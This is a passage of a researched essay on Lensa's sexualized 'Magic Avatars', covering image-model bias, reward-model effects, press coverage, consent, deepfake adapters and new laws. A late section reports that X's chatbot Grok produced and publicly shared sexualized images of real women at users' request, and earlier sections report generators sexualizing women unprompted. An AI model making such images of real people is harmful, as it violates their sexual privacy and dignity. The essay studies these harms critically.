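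The strict filter scored each image on how likely it was to be unsafe, with a cutoff of 0.1 according to the documentation in Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*. It removed many harmless pictures. In Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company said the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate people. Version 2.1, which used a looser setting, came out five days before Heikkilä's article, so the stricter version she described was already out of date. Ghosh and Caliskan's high scores for Latin American women come from the looser version, so we can't tell from them whether the strict filter would have done better.

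Version 2 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP encoder with an OpenCLIP one, but there is little reason to expect this reduced the bias. The smaller OpenCLIP model that Wolfe and colleagues tested linked professional women with sex in all three fields, including science, where most of OpenAI's models showed no significant effect.

### Newer image generators

An image model can produce nudity even when it was trained only on pictures marked as safe for work, which suggests that the training data is not the whole problem. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 with F-Lite, which the design company Freepik trained on 80 million images marked as safe. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 pictures, half from each model, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 6 (not safe). About 22% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale.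 The two models' average ratings differed by only a few hundredths of a point, and some of F-Lite's pictures contained nudity.

This is discouraging for filtering, but Stability AI had also improved its selection of images for version 3.5, so the result doesn't compare filtered with unfiltered data. It is also unclear how accurate Freepik's safety labels were. If 1% were wrong, F-Lite would have been trained on 800,000 unsafe pictures.

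Dinkar and colleagues also found no simple gap between women and men. With neutral descriptions, such as "narrow lips", pictures of both had low ratings. Unflattering descriptions raised the ratings for both, and flattering ones raised them for men. This may be partly because the researchers requested full-length pictures and often described bodies, which could easily produce shirtless men. Still, the result suggests that what Wolfe and colleagues found in 2022 may not hold for every later model and every kind of prompt.

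Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found a difference between the sexes in a smaller version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They generated faces of Asian, Black and white people and compared those from neutral prompts with those from prompts for "attractive" or "unattractive" people. As measured with CLIP, neutral women's faces were closer to the attractive ones and neutral men's faces to the unattractive ones. In version 2.1, the neutral faces of both sexes were closer to the unattractive ones. These results concern attractiveness rather than undress, but the paper also reports "gendered exposure patterns" in the newer model.

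There is less evidence about the commercial generators that most people use. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". The two models had strong but different defaults for gender, race and skin tone. The study did not examine how much clothing the people in the pictures wore.

### Scores for attractive pictures

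Bias can also enter through software that judges pictures after a model has drawn them. Developers use reward models, which predict how good people will find a picture, to select training images, to adjust generators and to choose among finished results. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens when a generator aims for a high score. They left the generator $G$ and the prompt $p$ unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise $\varepsilon$, looking for

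$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R(G(\varepsilon, p), p)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. They did this step by step, with an additional term to regularize the noise, and compared the picture before and after.

The prompts were ordinary, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". When the images were optimized for PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between generated pictures, the share that an NSFW classifier flagged rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The proportion of bare skin also rose more than twice as much for the women. The generator and the prompt stayed the same, so optimizing for a higher score must have caused the change. The generator still had to be able to draw such pictures, so this finding adds to the training-data explanation rather than replacing it.

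Another score they tested, LAION's aesthetic predictor, bears directly on Lensa because Stable Diffusion's developers used this kind of software to select "visually attractive" images for further training. With one of the three generators, this score too raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men. They adjusted noise rather than selecting training images, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, Stable Diffusion was trained further on a collection in which a larger share of the pictures of women were revealing than in the web scrape it came from.

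## Reactions to the article and the dispute over responsibility

Other writers quickly summarized or cited Heikkilä's article. IAPP's *Popular AI avatar creator can produce nonconsensual explicit images of users* (2022), a summary for privacy professionals, appeared the next day, and Business Insider cited her in its account of the backlash against the app. Some retellings changed details. Polygon, for example, reported that several of her white female colleagues had received milder avatars, although she had described only one.

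Miltner, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, studied 135 English-language articles about Lensa. She searched the news database Nexis for "Lensa AI" from November 2022 to July 2023 and kept 83 articles after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. She found the other 52 by following links until nothing new turned up. Then she labelled recurring content, such as "cleavage" or "selfies", and grouped the labels into three themes. One article could have more than one theme.

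| Theme | All (135) | US (46) | Mexico (42) | UK (19) | India (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' use of people's data | 56% | 76% | 36% | 63% | 53% |
| Biased content | 47% | 65% | 19% | 63% | 53% |
| How people used the app | 37% | 39% | 43% | 47% | 24% |

"Biased content" covers the sexualized avatars and complaints that the app lightened people's skin. Coverage peaked on 8 December, after TechCrunch and Wired had reported explicit images, and again on 13 December, the day after Heikkilä's article. Miltner links the second peak to Heikkilä, but The Cut also published Mercado's test on the 12th, and Prisma Labs announced its new safeguards on the 13th, so these may have prompted some of that day's articles. Miltner also found that a handful of articles in American technology publications, including Heikkilä's, supplied the topics for the critical coverage and that other outlets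 often linked to them, which is better evidence of Heikkilä's influence than the timing.

Heikkilä reported 16 topless avatars and 14 in skimpy clothes in MIT Technology Review. Miltner swaps the two numbers.

In the research literature, Wolfe and colleagues cite the article (reference 37) for the statement that Lensa outraged the public because it sexualized girls and women but not men, and did so without permission from users or data owners. The article supports only part of this. Heikkilä tested no photographs of children, gave no count for men and did not discuss whether the owners of the training images had given permission.

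*Misogynistic data sets and Magic Avatars* (2022), a comment by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that users had seen men depicted as "astronauts, explorers and inventors". Heikkilä's subheading lists the same three occupations in the same order, but the comment doesn't name her.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as incident 423, with five press reports, including Heikkilä's. Its entry, *Lensa AI's Produced Unintended Sexually Explicit or Suggestive "Magic Avatars" for Women*, names six alleged developers, among them Stability AI and LAION. Yet the classification software listed the main cause as "AI", the intent as "unintentional" and the timing as "post-deployment". Prisma Labs and its critics disagreed about whether AI was the main cause.

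### Who was responsible

Prisma Labs told Heikkilä that "sporadic sexualization" happens to people of all genders, in different ways. This may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the rates differ by gender, and the company gave no figures. It could have measured the rates by running the app on test photographs of women and men.

The company also pointed to its customers' photographs, with a spokesperson telling the Wall Street Journal that results "highly depend on the quality of inputs" (O'Brien, 2022, *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm*). TechCrunch's test with doctored nudes showed that inputs can matter a great deal. But O'Brien interviewed Sarah White, a tech executive who bought three batches of avatars, 350 images in all, to find out why hers were so sexualized. White used a different set of photographs each time, one of which showed only her face. She was fully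 clothed in all the photographs and still got a number of topless avatars.

Prisma Labs mainly argued that nobody had intended the bias. Its chief executive, Andrey Usoltsev, told the Journal that neither his company nor Stability AI "could consciously apply any representation biases". The company told Polygon, "Essentially, AI is holding a mirror to our society." Steed argued in MIT Technology Review that people make decisions at every stage, including which training data to use, whether to build the model, and whether to take steps against its biases.

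Both can be right, because a company can sell a biased app without meaning to and still be responsible if it could have foreseen the bias and reduced it. Prisma Labs could have foreseen it, because LAION had warned against deploying models without examining their biases and Stability AI had acknowledged that its model might "produce unsafe content". Prisma Labs could also have reduced the bias, since it introduced safeguards against nudes within weeks of launching Magic Avatars and could probably have had some ready before the launch.

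Steed doesn't divide the responsibility among the companies, and each could blame another. LAION published pornography with tags and a warning, Stability AI's developers trained on parts of LAION's collection but supplied a safety filter, and Prisma Labs apparently left the filter out. LAION also made a less visible choice when it used software to score how attractive images are. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines that software and warns that sexual abuse with image generators could get worse if the scores bring more pictures of women into training data, but it leaves the link to future research.

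Ghosh and Caliskan also don't blame the dataset alone. They mention designers' choices and the people who annotated LAION's images, though the second is less convincing because LAION took its captions from existing alt-text. Caliskan and Steed, the two experts in Heikkilä's article, had earlier co-written a paper on bias in image models, so they were not entirely independent of each other.

Heikkilä went further than Steed, writing that the app's developers had chosen to give men space suits and women "cosmic G-strings and fairy wings". In MIT Technology Review's newsletter the next day, she called the company's answer "not good enough" and wrote that somebody had consciously decided to "highlight certain body parts". Mercado's lists of styles support her claim about the fairy wings. But there is no public evidence that Prisma Labs asked for G-strings or large breasts in its prompts, and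 the experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that the model could have added these unprompted. Failing to prevent this was still a choice by the company, but a less damning one than asking for it.

Some customers liked how Lensa exaggerated gender. The artist Jake Elwes told O'Brien that the app was causing "some trans euphoria" because it made trans men look more masculine and trans women more feminine. Prisma Labs could have kept this benefit and avoided some of the stereotyping by offering every style to everyone.

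### Did the press make the harm look inevitable?

Published criticism of Heikkilä's article itself is scarce. Miltner makes the most developed objection, which concerns the press coverage as a whole. She argues that reporters blamed Stable Diffusion and its training data "almost exclusively" and presented the harm as regrettable but impossible to fix. She calls this discursive closure, the communication scholar Stanley Deetz's term for discussion that shuts out alternatives before anyone has considered them. If a biased society produces biased data, which produces biased avatars, then no particular company has to act, and customers who object can only stay away, as the British edition of Glamour advised its readers to do.

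Miltner found one far-reaching proposal in the press, from the artist Molly Crabapple, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that LAION-5B should be deleted and rebuilt from work submitted voluntarily. Miltner adds that companies can withdraw a product, as Google did in February 2024 when its Gemini image generator produced offensive pictures.

The charge about blame doesn't fit Heikkilä's article well. She writes that "it's not just the training data that is to blame", quotes Steed, criticizes the developers and reports that Lensa appeared not to have used an available filter. Miltner quotes Prisma Labs' spokesperson from the article but leaves out Steed, which makes the article look more one-sided than it is. Still, Heikkilä writes more than twice as many paragraphs about the data and CLIP as about the companies' choices, and readers seem to have remembered the data. The IAPP summary, for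 example, mentions LAION-5B and Caliskan but not Steed.

The charge of inevitability fits somewhat better. Heikkilä proposes no remedy of her own, such as calling on Prisma Labs to test the app or suspend the feature, and she ends with Caliskan's question about whether "this is how we want to see women". But a news report doesn't have to propose remedies, and she did report the filters that Stability AI and LAION had introduced. Her hope in the newsletter that people would deal with these issues before they got worse is vague but not fatalistic.

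Miltner counted how many articles mentioned bias, but not how many blamed the data, the companies or both. Anyone could test her claim by doing the second count for the 63 articles on biased content.

She also suspects that Lensa received so much attention partly because stories about an app making pornography from people's photographs attract clicks. Heikkilä's headline is open to this criticism. "Undressed me" suggests that the app removed the clothes from a photograph, but it drew new pictures based on her selfies, as the article itself correctly explains.

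### Three complaints about consent

Heikkilä had agreed to portraits, but complained that the app had shown her nude without her consent. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates the harm of distributing a sexual image of someone from the harm of generating it, which infringes the person's sexual privacy even if nobody shares the image. Only the harm of generating the image applies to Heikkilä, because the app sent the avatars to her and she decided what to publish.

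Other critics objected to what Prisma Labs could do with customers' photographs. The service worked by training a copy of the model on them, so anyone who ordered avatars had to accept that use. But according to Miltner, the privacy policy at the time also allowed the company to train the app on those photographs, which wasn't necessary to fill an order. Heikkilä doesn't discuss this.

Artists had a different complaint, that nobody had asked them before putting their work into LAION-5B. "It just feels wrong to use people's life work without consent," the illustrator Amy Stelladia said, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Popular A.I. Photo App Lensa Stealing From Artists?* Prisma Labs replied that its outputs were not exact replicas of any artwork, which addresses copying but not permission. Other people had also found pictures of themselves in the collection and had no idea how they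 got there. Some women in the pornography that Birhane and colleagues found, such as the celebrities in doctored photographs, had presumably never agreed to the pictures being made.

Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. A developer could license every training image and delete every customer's photographs immediately, and still produce nude images that no one had requested.

### Nudes made on purpose

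Heikkilä warned that nothing was stopping people from using Lensa to make nude images of children, or of women from their social media pictures. In such abuse, one person deliberately requests a sexual image of another, whereas Heikkilä was the customer and nobody had requested nudes of her. Removing a model's bias would not prevent this abuse, because a model that never adds nudity unprompted may still draw it on request.

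The kind of training that Prisma Labs did for each order soon became easy to do at home. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a model's large tables of numbers, $W$, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that people can share and add to their own copy of Stable Diffusion.

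Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that making an adapter for a particular person takes as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. They counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on the website Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the people targeted were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and inferred sexual purposes from names, tags and descriptions. Their figures therefore show how available the tools were but not how many nudes people made with them.

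Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found 33,804 adapters on Civitai that imitated real people, about 15% of all adapters there. Hawkins and colleagues probably counted most of the same models, so the two figures support each other but shouldn't be added together. Nudify XL, one of the site's 30 most popular adapters, had 363,060 downloads. Civitai later banned models of real people, but about 5,000 of these models were moved to Hugging Face, and a ban can't remove copies already on people's computers.

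By the end of 2025, people could make sexualized images of others without training a model. Users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs that others had posted, with requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini" (Fortune, 2026). Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, according to estimates reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X limited image generation to paying subscribers (University of Oxford, 2026). New filters later appeared to reduce the undressing of real people, but Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

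Heikkilä's warning came true on a far larger scale than Lensa's. Lensa probably had little to do with it, since these people used other tools.

### What the new laws cover

In December 2022, Mishcon de Reya pointed out that British law protected victims of revenge porn much better than victims of deepfakes. The firm hoped the Online Safety Bill would criminalise creating deepfake pornography, but the resulting act covered only sharing it, as Hawkins and colleagues note. England and Wales made creation an offence through a separate law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish such images or threaten to. South Korea imposes up to three years in prison even for watching them.

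Some newer laws target the software. Minnesota banned nudification apps and allowed victims to sue the providers, and a court rejected an attempt by xAI, the company behind Grok, to block the law (Sunil, 2026, *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps*). A similar ban under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the ban took effect, Köver (2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*) described how a user could get a few free images with just an email address, and asked who would enforce the ban.

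Heikkilä's avatars would mostly have fallen outside these laws. The English offence requires someone to create the image intentionally, and nobody did. The EU ban comes closer to covering them, because the wording quoted by Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, doesn't mention intent and requires explicit consent "for that generation", which an order for portraits would hardly provide. But the ban covers only realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities. It probably wouldn't cover the 14 avatars in skimpy clothes or any that looked like anime, and Heikkilä could not recognize herself in her female avatars. At most, it might apply to some of the 16 topless ones.

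### Biased images as training data

Caliskan's warning, that biased images would become training data and make later models worse, is harder to check. Whether it comes true depends on how much the models exaggerate what they learn. Suppose that a share $b$ of the pictures of women in a training set is sexualized, that generated pictures make up a share $g$ of the next set, and that models sexualize women $a$ times as often as their training data does. The new share is

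$$b' = (1-g)\,b + g\,a\,b = b\,[1 + g(a-1)]$$

With $b$ at 10%, $g$ at 20% and $a$ at 1.5, the share rises to 11% and keeps rising if the process repeats. If $a$ is 1, generated pictures make no difference, however many there are. Developers could push $a$ below 1 by filtering their data or their models' output, and the share would fall.

Later models could learn from a large supply of sexual images. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on more than 40 million images from Civitai and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. When comparing women and men, they defined NSFW broadly, counting every image above the site's mildest rating. By that standard, 85% of the images of women and 74% of those of men were NSFW. The difference in numbers was larger, with about six women for every man.

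They also prompted the site's ten most popular full models with the single words "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes, and the contrast was stronger than in the versions of Stable Diffusion that most of these models were based on. This suggests that $a$ is well above 1 for these models, although the test used the same starting noise throughout and may not be typical of them. But the results don't show the loop that Caliskan described. The models' creators may simply have trained them on sexual pictures that they liked, and most don't disclose their training data.

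Wagner and Cetinic did find software-generated captions in the training data. Few creators write captions by hand, and more than 70% of the adapters had captions that matched the vocabulary of tagging programs trained on Danbooru, an anime website with many sexually explicit tags. Programs trained on this one website have therefore influenced thousands of image models. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual tag.

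In their paper, Ghosh and Caliskan blurred the sexualized pictures that Stable Diffusion had produced, because publishing them unblurred would have added to the number of such pictures online.
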